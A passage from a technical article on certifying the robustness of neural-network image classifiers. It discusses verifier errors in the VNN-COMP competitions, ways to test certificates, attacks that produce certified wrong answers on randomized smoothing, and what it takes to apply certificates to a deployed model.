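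Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity argued in 2025 that bounding what a network returns when it runs takes much more computation than bounding its output over the real numbers. They built networks that detect the order and precision of the operations around them and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to these networks.

Their networks were deliberately built to mislead the verifier, so the result matters most to someone certifying a model from an untrusted supplier. For a network trained in good faith, rounding errors are normally tiny, and an author can allow for them by requiring the certified margin to exceed a small positive number instead of zero.

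### Errors in the verification competition

Programming mistakes are harder to anticipate. The best public record of them comes from the annual neural-network verification competition. In each problem, a tool must prove that a property holds, give a counterexample, or decline to answer. A correct answer earns 10 points, declining earns nothing, and an incorrect answer loses 150. A tool that guesses therefore gains points on average only if its guesses are right more than 93.75% of the time.

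A tool can reach that high threshold without proving anything. SobolBox samples inputs, searches for the extremes of the network's output, and reports that the property holds if the extremes it finds rule out a violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, since they are attack results presented as proofs. In the 2026 results from Ladner and colleagues, SobolBox received credit for 115 such answers on the 186 aircraft collision avoidance problems. It had no penalties and scored 84% as many points as the winners. On a set of image-generation problems, it gave 19 correct answers, but two incorrect ones reduced its score to zero.

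The table lists each tool's errors in the competition's regular track. The organisers scored the 2025 results twice, under different rules for accepting counterexamples. A dash means the tool did not take part.

| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance of 0.000001 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
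| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |

These counts include both false proofs and cases in which a tool claimed a violation but gave a missing or invalid counterexample. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that prepares them. The detailed results fit this explanation. On a set of 62 problems about aircraft maintenance, other tools found 17 counterexamples, and Agate received 17 penalties. Over the whole track, it received credit for 254 proofs and no counterexamples. A bug of this kind can't inflate certified accuracy, because a tool that wrongly claims a violation doesn't issue a certificate. The totals don't show how NeuralSAT's 94 errors divide between the two types, but anyone can check this in the individual answers, which the organisers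 publish.

The two columns for 2025 show how much a tiny tolerance can change the results. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe counterexamples that, because of rounding, violate a property on one computer but not on another. They therefore also scored the results with a tolerance of one millionth when checking for a violation, which raised the total number of errors from 62 to 495. For each tool, the number of credited proofs fell by the same number as its errors rose, so all 433 extra errors were claims of proof.

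Some of the 433 proofs may still have been correct, because a tool can correctly prove the original property while another finds a counterexample to a version loosened by a tolerance on the constraints. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues therefore required the input of every counterexample to satisfy the original constraints exactly, and they ran that input through the network with a fixed version of the software. A counterexample could overturn another tool's proof only if the resulting output violated the property exactly. If the output violated it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still got full points, but other tools' proofs stood. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the output from the fixed software is itself rounded, so cases very close to the boundary can still depend on the software.

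The strongest tools made very few recorded errors. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems with one error. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 with none, although an AI coding agent built it over two months. But the organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. When tools disagree, a valid counterexample shows that the claimed proof is false. If nobody finds one, a false proof counts as correct, so the recorded number of false proofs is a lower bound on the real number.

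The size of the gap depends on the problems. One benchmark uses small vision transformers, and its designers removed the images for which a strong attack had found an adversarial example. They warn that the benchmark may therefore not expose unsound tools. Another, based on CIFAR-100, deliberately keeps such images, which make up about 18% of its problems.

### Problems with known answers

A more reliable way to test a certifier is to give it problems whose answers are known. The designer of the competition's SAT ReLU benchmark generated 100 logical formulas in true-or-false variables, 50 with a solution and 50 without, and converted each into a network with one hidden layer. The network has a counterexample exactly when its formula has a solution. If a tool reports a proof that a network built from a solvable formula has no counterexample, the tool is wrong, whether or not anyone finds the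 counterexample.

These networks look nothing like image classifiers, so they would not reveal a bug in how a verifier handles convolutions, for instance. SoundnessBench is closer to normal use. Zhou and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024, training networks to misclassify particular points inside the perturbation set while making those points hard for ordinary attacks to find. The resulting problems exposed bugs in established verifiers. The 2026 competition included 60 problems of this type on two networks, one plain and one residual (with shortcut connections between layers). Both use only standard operations, so a tool's failure is hard to attribute to an unusual layer.

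SoundnessBench belongs to the regular track, so the totals in the table include it. PyRAT and Vibecheck entered every benchmark and have no recorded errors, and α,β-CROWN has at most one on these problems. These low counts are weaker evidence of soundness than they appear, partly because a tool that runs out of time on a problem makes no error. Ladner and colleagues also say only that they will explore using known answers as the ground truth, so under the 2026 rules a tool apparently loses points for a false proof only if a competing tool finds the hidden point, which the designers chose so that attacks would miss it. Comparing a certifier's answers directly with the known ones would be a better test.

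Even a perfect result is only limited evidence that a certifier is sound. A certifier that wrongly certified 5% of problems with hidden counterexamples would still make no errors on 60 of them about 5% of the time.

### Attacking a certificate

Anyone with access to the model can test published certificates by attacking them. For each certified image, the tester searches within the certified radius for a change that alters the prediction. One confirmed success refutes that image's certificate. If the certifier is deterministic, it also proves that there is an error in the theorem, the arithmetic or the code, which casts doubt on all the other certificates.

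The test has to be done image by image. Suppose a model has a certified accuracy of 45% and an accuracy under attack of 53% on 1,000 images. The certified accuracy is the lower of the two, as it should be, but the attack may still have succeeded on five of the 450 certified images. Detecting this requires a list of which images were certified and which were broken.

To confirm that an attack succeeded, the tester repeats the 2026 competition's check by storing the altered image in the format the model receives, recomputing the size of the change in higher precision, and running the model on the stored image. If the change exceeds the certified radius, even by a rounding error, the result does not disprove the certificate.

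A failed attack proves as little about a certificate as it does about an uncertified defense, and the choice of attack matters again for the same reasons. An author who wants the certificates to survive has no incentive to attack them well. If the certifier is sound, every attack inside the certified radius must fail, so the tester also needs some evidence that the attack can find adversarial examples where they exist. One option is to run it outside the radius first, where Cohen and colleagues' attack on their own ImageNet classifier found adversarial examples. If an attack finds nothing even at several times the radius, its failure inside the radius is very weak evidence that the certificates are valid.

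Bound propagation permits a more sensitive test, because the certifier computes a range for every unit in the network. The tester can run the network on permitted inputs and check whether every unit's value stays within its range. Any value outside its range by more than rounding error reveals a bug, even if no prediction changes. ACT, a tool in the 2026 competition, has such a check built in. It still made ten errors, though some or all may have been invalid counterexamples.

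### Confirming an attack on a smoothed classifier

An attack's apparent success against randomized smoothing needs statistical confirmation, because the tester can only estimate what the smoothed classifier returns. If the simple formula certifies class A with radius R, then the classifier should return A for more than half of the noisy copies at every point closer than R. Suppose an attack produces a point x′ within that radius where A's true share is 51%. With only 100 noisy copies, A gets fewer than half of the votes about 38% of the time, so a tester who tries many such points will soon find one that looks like a success even though the certificate holds there.

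After choosing x′, the tester draws a large new sample there, as CERTIFY does after choosing a class, so that luck in the choice doesn't bias the estimate. If the classifier labels 49,000 of 100,000 new copies as A, then A's true share is below 49.5% with 99.9% confidence, and the certificate is false.

A single counterexample x′ doesn't show that the method is unsound, because the failure probability α allows an occasional false certificate. The tester should run CERTIFY again at the original image with fresh noise. If the new radius excludes x′, the first certificate may have been bad luck. If the new radius also includes x′, luck is no longer a good explanation, and the fault probably lies in the theorem's assumptions, the noise generator or the code. The number of refuted certificates also helps to distinguish bad luck from a fault. With α = 0.001, chance can account for about one false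 certificate in 1,000 attempts, but not for 20.

If the smoothing noise level σ varies by input, the tester must evaluate x′ with the σ that the system would choose at x′. Reusing the σ from the original image would hide the error that Súkeník and colleagues found.

### Second certifiers and checkable proofs

Running a second certifier can expose bugs that an attack would miss. If one program certifies an image and the other finds a valid counterexample, the first is wrong. If both certify it, a programming mistake is less likely, unless they share the faulty code. For example, SuperSimple computes its bounds with the same library as α,β-CROWN, so a bug in that library could affect both.

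A second certifier helps least on the hardest images. The 2026 competition included 60 difficult problems from networks trained for certification. α,β-CROWN proved 27 of them, Vibecheck 22, NeuralSAT 16 and PyRAT 6. Vibecheck therefore left at least five of α,β-CROWN's proofs unconfirmed. When only one tool reports a proof and no attack succeeds, no outside evidence shows whether the proof is right.

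A machine-checkable proof would settle such cases. The certifier outputs the proof in a form that a much simpler program can verify. For the branch-and-bound example with input (0.14, 0), the proof would list two cases, x₁ ≤ 0 and x₁ ≥ 0, with lower bounds on the margin of 0.3 and 0.02. The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole perturbation set and that each bound follows from the network's weights. This check doesn't depend on how the certifier found the split, so bugs in the search can't lead to a false certificate. The checker can also use exact fractions, which removes rounding errors from the proof but not from the deployed network.

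For a large network, the list of cases can be extremely long, and few authors publish one. Ladner and colleagues call requiring such proofs from competitors a longer-term goal. Until then, authors can at least publish the network, the certifier's exact version and settings, and the result for each image, so that others can attack the certificates or run a different certifier on the same images.

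## Using certificates on a deployed model

A valid certificate proves that a model gives the same answer for every input within the stated radius, but not that the answer is right. This causes no trouble on a test set, because every image comes with its true class and certified accuracy counts only the images that the model classifies correctly. A deployed model receives images with no recorded true class, so an operator can't check its predictions in the same way, and even a large radius does not prove that they are correct.

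### Constant but wrong

A model can become more constant while becoming less accurate. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers at several noise levels and measured accuracy separately for each of the ten classes:

| σ | Mean radius of correct predictions | Accuracy on the worst class (%) | Accuracy on the best class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
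| 0.12 | 0.34 | 67.8 | 93.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 42.4 | 81.9 |
| 1.0 | 1.07 | 20.8 | 72.8 |
| 3.0 | 1.80 | 1.2 | 41.0 |

The radii grow fivefold from the first row to the last, while the model loses almost all its accuracy on the worst class. Mohapatra and colleagues attribute the imbalance between classes to the way heavy noise spreads the noisy copies of an image over a wide area, so that a class occupying a small region of image space loses votes to the classes around it.

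The table compares different models. Within one model, a larger radius means more of the noisy copies agree, and on ordinary images agreement is probably correlated with correctness. An operator can measure the strength of this correlation on labelled data, but it may not hold for images an attacker has altered.

### Whether a certificate shows that an input is clean

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that a certificate cannot show whether someone has tampered with an input. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

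1. A certificate gives a distance within which the model's answer does not change.
2. The certifier computes this distance from the model alone, without knowing the true class.
3. Every imperfect model gets some inputs wrong, and around some of those its wrong answer is constant. The certifier issues certificates there too.
4. An attacker may be able to turn an ordinary image into one of those inputs.
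5. A certificate can therefore belong to a clean image or an altered one, and nothing in it distinguishes the two.

An extreme example is a classifier that predicts the same class for every input, so it receives a certificate even on images it misclassifies.

The first three premises follow from the definition of a certificate. Experiments are needed to determine whether an attacker can reach certified wrong answers without making an obvious change to the input, and two papers have tested this on smoothed classifiers.

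Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, altered images so that the classifier gave a wrong answer with a large radius. Whenever the classifier did not abstain on the original image, the less restricted version of their attack found such an alteration. The table compares mean radii:

| Dataset | σ | Unaltered images | Altered images, wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
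| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

In experiments on CIFAR-10, the altered images had larger radii on average than the real ones at every noise level, so an operator who trusted predictions with large radii would have trusted the altered images more. Ghiasi and colleagues say that the altered images had larger radii on average without limiting the claim to CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet their radii were clearly smaller at the two higher noise levels. The search on ImageNet covered only ten of the 999 wrong classes to save computation, and a fuller one might have found larger radii.

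In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues obtained similar results on ImageNet with smaller changes. They tested each model on 100 images it classified correctly, allowing ℓ2 changes of length 2 to 10. Against an ensemble of three networks at σ = 0.25, they caused errors on nearly all the images, compared with about 40% for the method of Ghiasi and colleagues. When they required a certificate for one particular wrong class, they still succeeded on more than 80% of the images. Success rates were lower at higher noise levels. A smoothed classifier with a diffusion denoiser was the hardest to fool, though the success rate against it at σ = 0.25 still ranged from 30% to 100%, depending on the size of the change.

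In one example, the original image had a certified radius of 0.40, while an altered version at a distance of 4 had a radius of 1.23 for the wrong class. In another, the radius rose from 0.58 to 1.23. Both altered images have a radius of 1.23 because that is the largest that 1,000 noisy copies can certify at σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, so the model apparently gave every noisy copy of each image the same wrong label.

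It is less clear how noticeable the changes are. A change of length 4, spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph, moves each colour value by less than 3 on a scale of 0 to 255. Vo and colleagues also asked people to compare their images with those from the older attack, and people chose theirs as more natural 58% to 74% of the time. But both images were altered, so the study doesn't show that people would miss the changes in ordinary use.

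### Why the theorem survives

None of these results contradicts a certificate. In the first example, the certificate for the original covers distances up to 0.40 and the one for the altered image covers distances up to 1.23. The images are 4 apart, so the two balls don't meet and both certificates can be true. In general, if a model certifies different classes for x and x′ with radii R and R′, and both certificates are true, then

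‖x − x′‖ ≥ R + R′.

Ghiasi and colleagues describe their altered images as lying outside the certified radius, and Vo and colleagues say that their attack does not invalidate the certificates. But a radius can't be read as a sign of safety, because a large radius around a wrong answer means only that small further changes won't correct it.

Certified accuracy still measures robustness on labelled images. If the deployed model receives images similar to the test images, certified accuracy also estimates how often the model will withstand an attacker limited to changes within the radius.

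A certificate on a live input can also be useful if the operator has an independent reason to believe that no attacker can change an input by more than ε. Suppose the system receives x′ and certifies class c with a radius larger than ε. The original image x lies within ε of x′, so the certificate covers it and the model would have answered c for x as well. The attacker therefore has not changed the answer, though the model may be wrong about both images.

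Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the model's answer stays the same under such a limit, but rightly add that the answer may still be wrong and someone may still have altered the image. For many purposes, though, it is enough to know that tampering made no difference. Their argument is strongest where the operator has no reason to assume a limit. Someone who uploads a digital file, for instance, can change it as much as they like. An ℓ2 limit also excludes many ordinary changes.

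### Publishing the radii

Should an operator show users the radius? In an earlier paper, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, gave an attack access to the certified radii and compared it with others that did not use them. The aim was to change the answer of a smoothed classifier with as small an ℓ2 change as possible. The table shows the share of images on which each attack succeeded and the median length of the successful changes:

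| Dataset | σ | Success with radii (%) | Median length | Success of PGD (%) | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91 | 0.83 | 92 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 96 | 1.26 | 99 | 1.46 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63 | 1.14 | 82 | 2.05 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52 | 1.43 | 91 | 3.42 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack that used radii succeeded about as often as PGD, with changes 10% to 14% smaller. The ImageNet result is harder to interpret because the changes were much smaller but the attack succeeded on far fewer images. The medians include only successes, so they may be smaller because the attack failed on the images that need larger changes. The attacks also differ in more than their access to radii, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the radii.

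Cullen and colleagues recommend releasing only the predicted class. Hiding only the radius would not be enough, because anyone who knows σ can recover the radius from the class probabilities. The attack still outperformed the others when the attacker had only an estimate of σ.

Keeping certificates secret helps only against attackers who lack the model. Carlini and colleagues recommend evaluating defenses against white-box attackers, who can run CERTIFY on any image themselves, so secrecy adds no protection in that setting. Publishing certificates cannot weaken the guarantee, but it could make attacks beyond the certified radius easier or less visible.

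The advice is compatible with publishing results for each test image so that others can check them. The attack needs radii for many altered versions of an image, and a list for a fixed test set supplies at most the first radius. The risk comes from a live service that returns a radius for any image a user submits.

### Answering without certifying

Most live systems could not afford to certify every input in any case. Cohen and colleagues therefore provide a second procedure, PREDICT, which returns a class without a radius:

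1. Draw n noisy copies of the input, run the base classifier on each, and count the votes for the two most common classes.
2. Calculate how likely a lead at least this large would be, in either direction, if the two classes were equally probable.
3. If that probability is at most α, return the leading class. Otherwise abstain.

With probability at least 1 − α, PREDICT either abstains or returns the smoothed classifier's actual prediction. It can use far fewer copies than CERTIFY because it only has to establish which class is most likely, whereas CERTIFY needs a precise lower bound on p_A. With 100 copies, PREDICT took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image and classified 65% of the images correctly. CERTIFY took 110 seconds per image.

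Using fewer copies leads to more abstentions. The table gives the abstention rates that Cohen and colleagues measured on ImageNet at σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. The middle column shows the share of votes the leading class needs to avoid an abstention when only two classes receive votes.

| Noisy copies n | Share the leader needs | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 55.3% | 4% |
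| 10,000 | 51.7% | 1% |

These rates are for ordinary images. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can force PREDICT to abstain often, even with changes slightly smaller than the certified radius. The certificate guarantees only that the right class keeps more than half the votes, and PREDICT may abstain on a bare majority.

In the earlier example, 99,000 of 100,000 copies agreed on one class, which gave a radius of 1.15 at σ = 0.5. After a change of length 1, the smoothing theorem guarantees that class only Φ(2.29 − 2), or about 61%, of the votes. If its true share is that low and one rival gets the rest, PREDICT will abstain about 85% of the time with 100 copies and almost never with 1,000.

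Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a radius within which the leading class stays ahead by a chosen margin. To guarantee it a share q of the votes, the same argument gives the radius

σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

With 100 copies, a share of 80% is enough for PREDICT to answer more than 99.9% of the time. In the example, requiring this share reduces the radius from 1.15 to 0.72. Reporting only the usual radius therefore overstates how large an attack the deployed model can withstand and still answer.

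Vo and colleagues recorded abstentions when they tried to obtain certificates for particular wrong classes. One model's abstention rate reached 84% at σ = 0.5 with changes of length up to 2. Their settings could certify a radius of at most 1.23 for this model, so the result doesn't measure how often an attacker could force abstention inside a certified radius. The result still shows that an attack can stop a system from answering even when it fails to produce the intended wrong answer.

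How the system handles abstentions matters as much as how often it abstains. If it falls back on the base classifier, an attacker can force an abstention and then exploit a network that has no certificate. If it passes the image to a person, an attacker can create a lot of work for them.

Cullen and colleagues argue that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information an operator can currently act on. But an attack alarm based on missing certificates would often be wrong. Suppose one input in 1,000 comes from an attacker and every attack causes PREDICT to abstain. If PREDICT also abstained on 1% of ordinary images, about ten of every eleven alarms would be false. With 100 copies and an abstention rate of 12%, more than 99% of alarms would be false. The alarm would also miss any attack that produced a confident wrong answer.

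### Checking that the deployed model is the certified one

A smoothing certificate applies to one base classifier and one noise level, and a bound-propagation certificate applies to one set of weights. Developers often change a network between evaluation and release, for example by retraining it on newer data or quantizing it (storing its numbers with fewer bits so that it runs faster). The old certificates don't automatically carry over to the new network, even if its ordinary accuracy is the same.

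The effect of quantization on smoothing is easy to bound. If the quantized network disagrees with the original on at most a fraction η of the noisy copies of an image, the probability of the leading class falls by at most η. In the running example, η = 0.01 lowers the bound on p_A from 0.989 to 0.979 and the radius from 1.15 to 1.02. But estimating η takes many noisy copies of each image, so the developer may as well run CERTIFY on the quantized network.

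To apply a bound-propagation certificate to a quantized version of the network, the developer would have to prove a limit on how much quantization changes any score over the whole perturbation set. If no score changes by more than τ, every margin shrinks by at most 2τ. Comparing the two networks on sample images can't establish τ, just as a failed attack can't establish robustness, because both leave some inputs untested. It is safer to certify the quantized network itself, using a certifier that models the deployed system's arithmetic, since rounding can differ between platforms.

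Preprocessing changes what the radius means. Suppose a certificate with radius R applies to the image that enters the classifier, but an attacker alters the photograph before the system prepares it. If preparation never increases the distance between two images by more than a factor L, the certificate covers changes to the photograph shorter than

R/L.

Doubling the contrast has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so it halves the certified radius. Many programs also divide colour values by their standard deviation, which is around 0.225 on ImageNet. If a developer adds the noise after this step and reports a radius of 1.0, the radius on the original colour scale is about 0.23.

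Some components have no useful Lipschitz constant L. For example, if a detector crops a photograph around a face, altering a few pixels could move the crop by one pixel. This would shift the whole picture, which may be a far larger ℓ2 change than the certificate allows. The classifier's certificate would still be true, but it would not cover the altered photograph.

With smoothing, a developer can avoid this gap by adding noise to the photograph itself and treating everything that follows, including the detector, as the base classifier. The certificate then covers the whole sequence. However, the system has to run every component on every noisy copy, and a detector that works badly on noisy photographs will lower p_A.

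An operator can largely check whether published certificates apply to a deployed model by running the certifier on labelled images through the complete deployed system and comparing the classes and radii with the published ones. The operator should also confirm that the weights, σ, number format and preprocessing code match the certified version. With randomized smoothing, small differences in the radii are normal because the noise is random, but a consistent drop suggests that something has changed.

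### Recommendations and current practice

Cullen and colleagues direct most of their recommendations at researchers. They ask for comparisons of computing time, memory and how well each method runs in parallel, because a method that suits a laboratory may not suit an operator. They cite the neural-network verification competition as a model, but note that it leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz methods. They also want tests on more varied data and some context for each radius, since a radius of 2 around an image could contain every other image in one dataset and none in another.

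Recommendations for deployment include giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model and building on open code that outsiders can audit. One example is OpenDP, a shared software project for privacy guarantees that checks both code and proofs. Researchers are also encouraged to study how an organisation should combine a certified radius with its other security checks.

The paper answers the objection that a partial guarantee is better than none by arguing that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other protections, leaving them with what it calls security theatre. This is plausible, but the paper supports it with studies of how people understand privacy guarantees and offers no comparable evidence about people who use certified classifiers. An operator can reduce the risk by stating the norm, the radius and what the system does when the classifier abstains wherever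 the word "certified" appears.

In 2025, Cullen and colleagues described certification research as still at a low level of technology readiness, and they gave no example of a product that relies on a certificate. Two general frameworks, the ISO/IEC 27001 standard for information security and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, call for continuous monitoring of risk. Cullen and colleagues suggested that certificates could contribute to this monitoring, but did not claim that either framework requires them.
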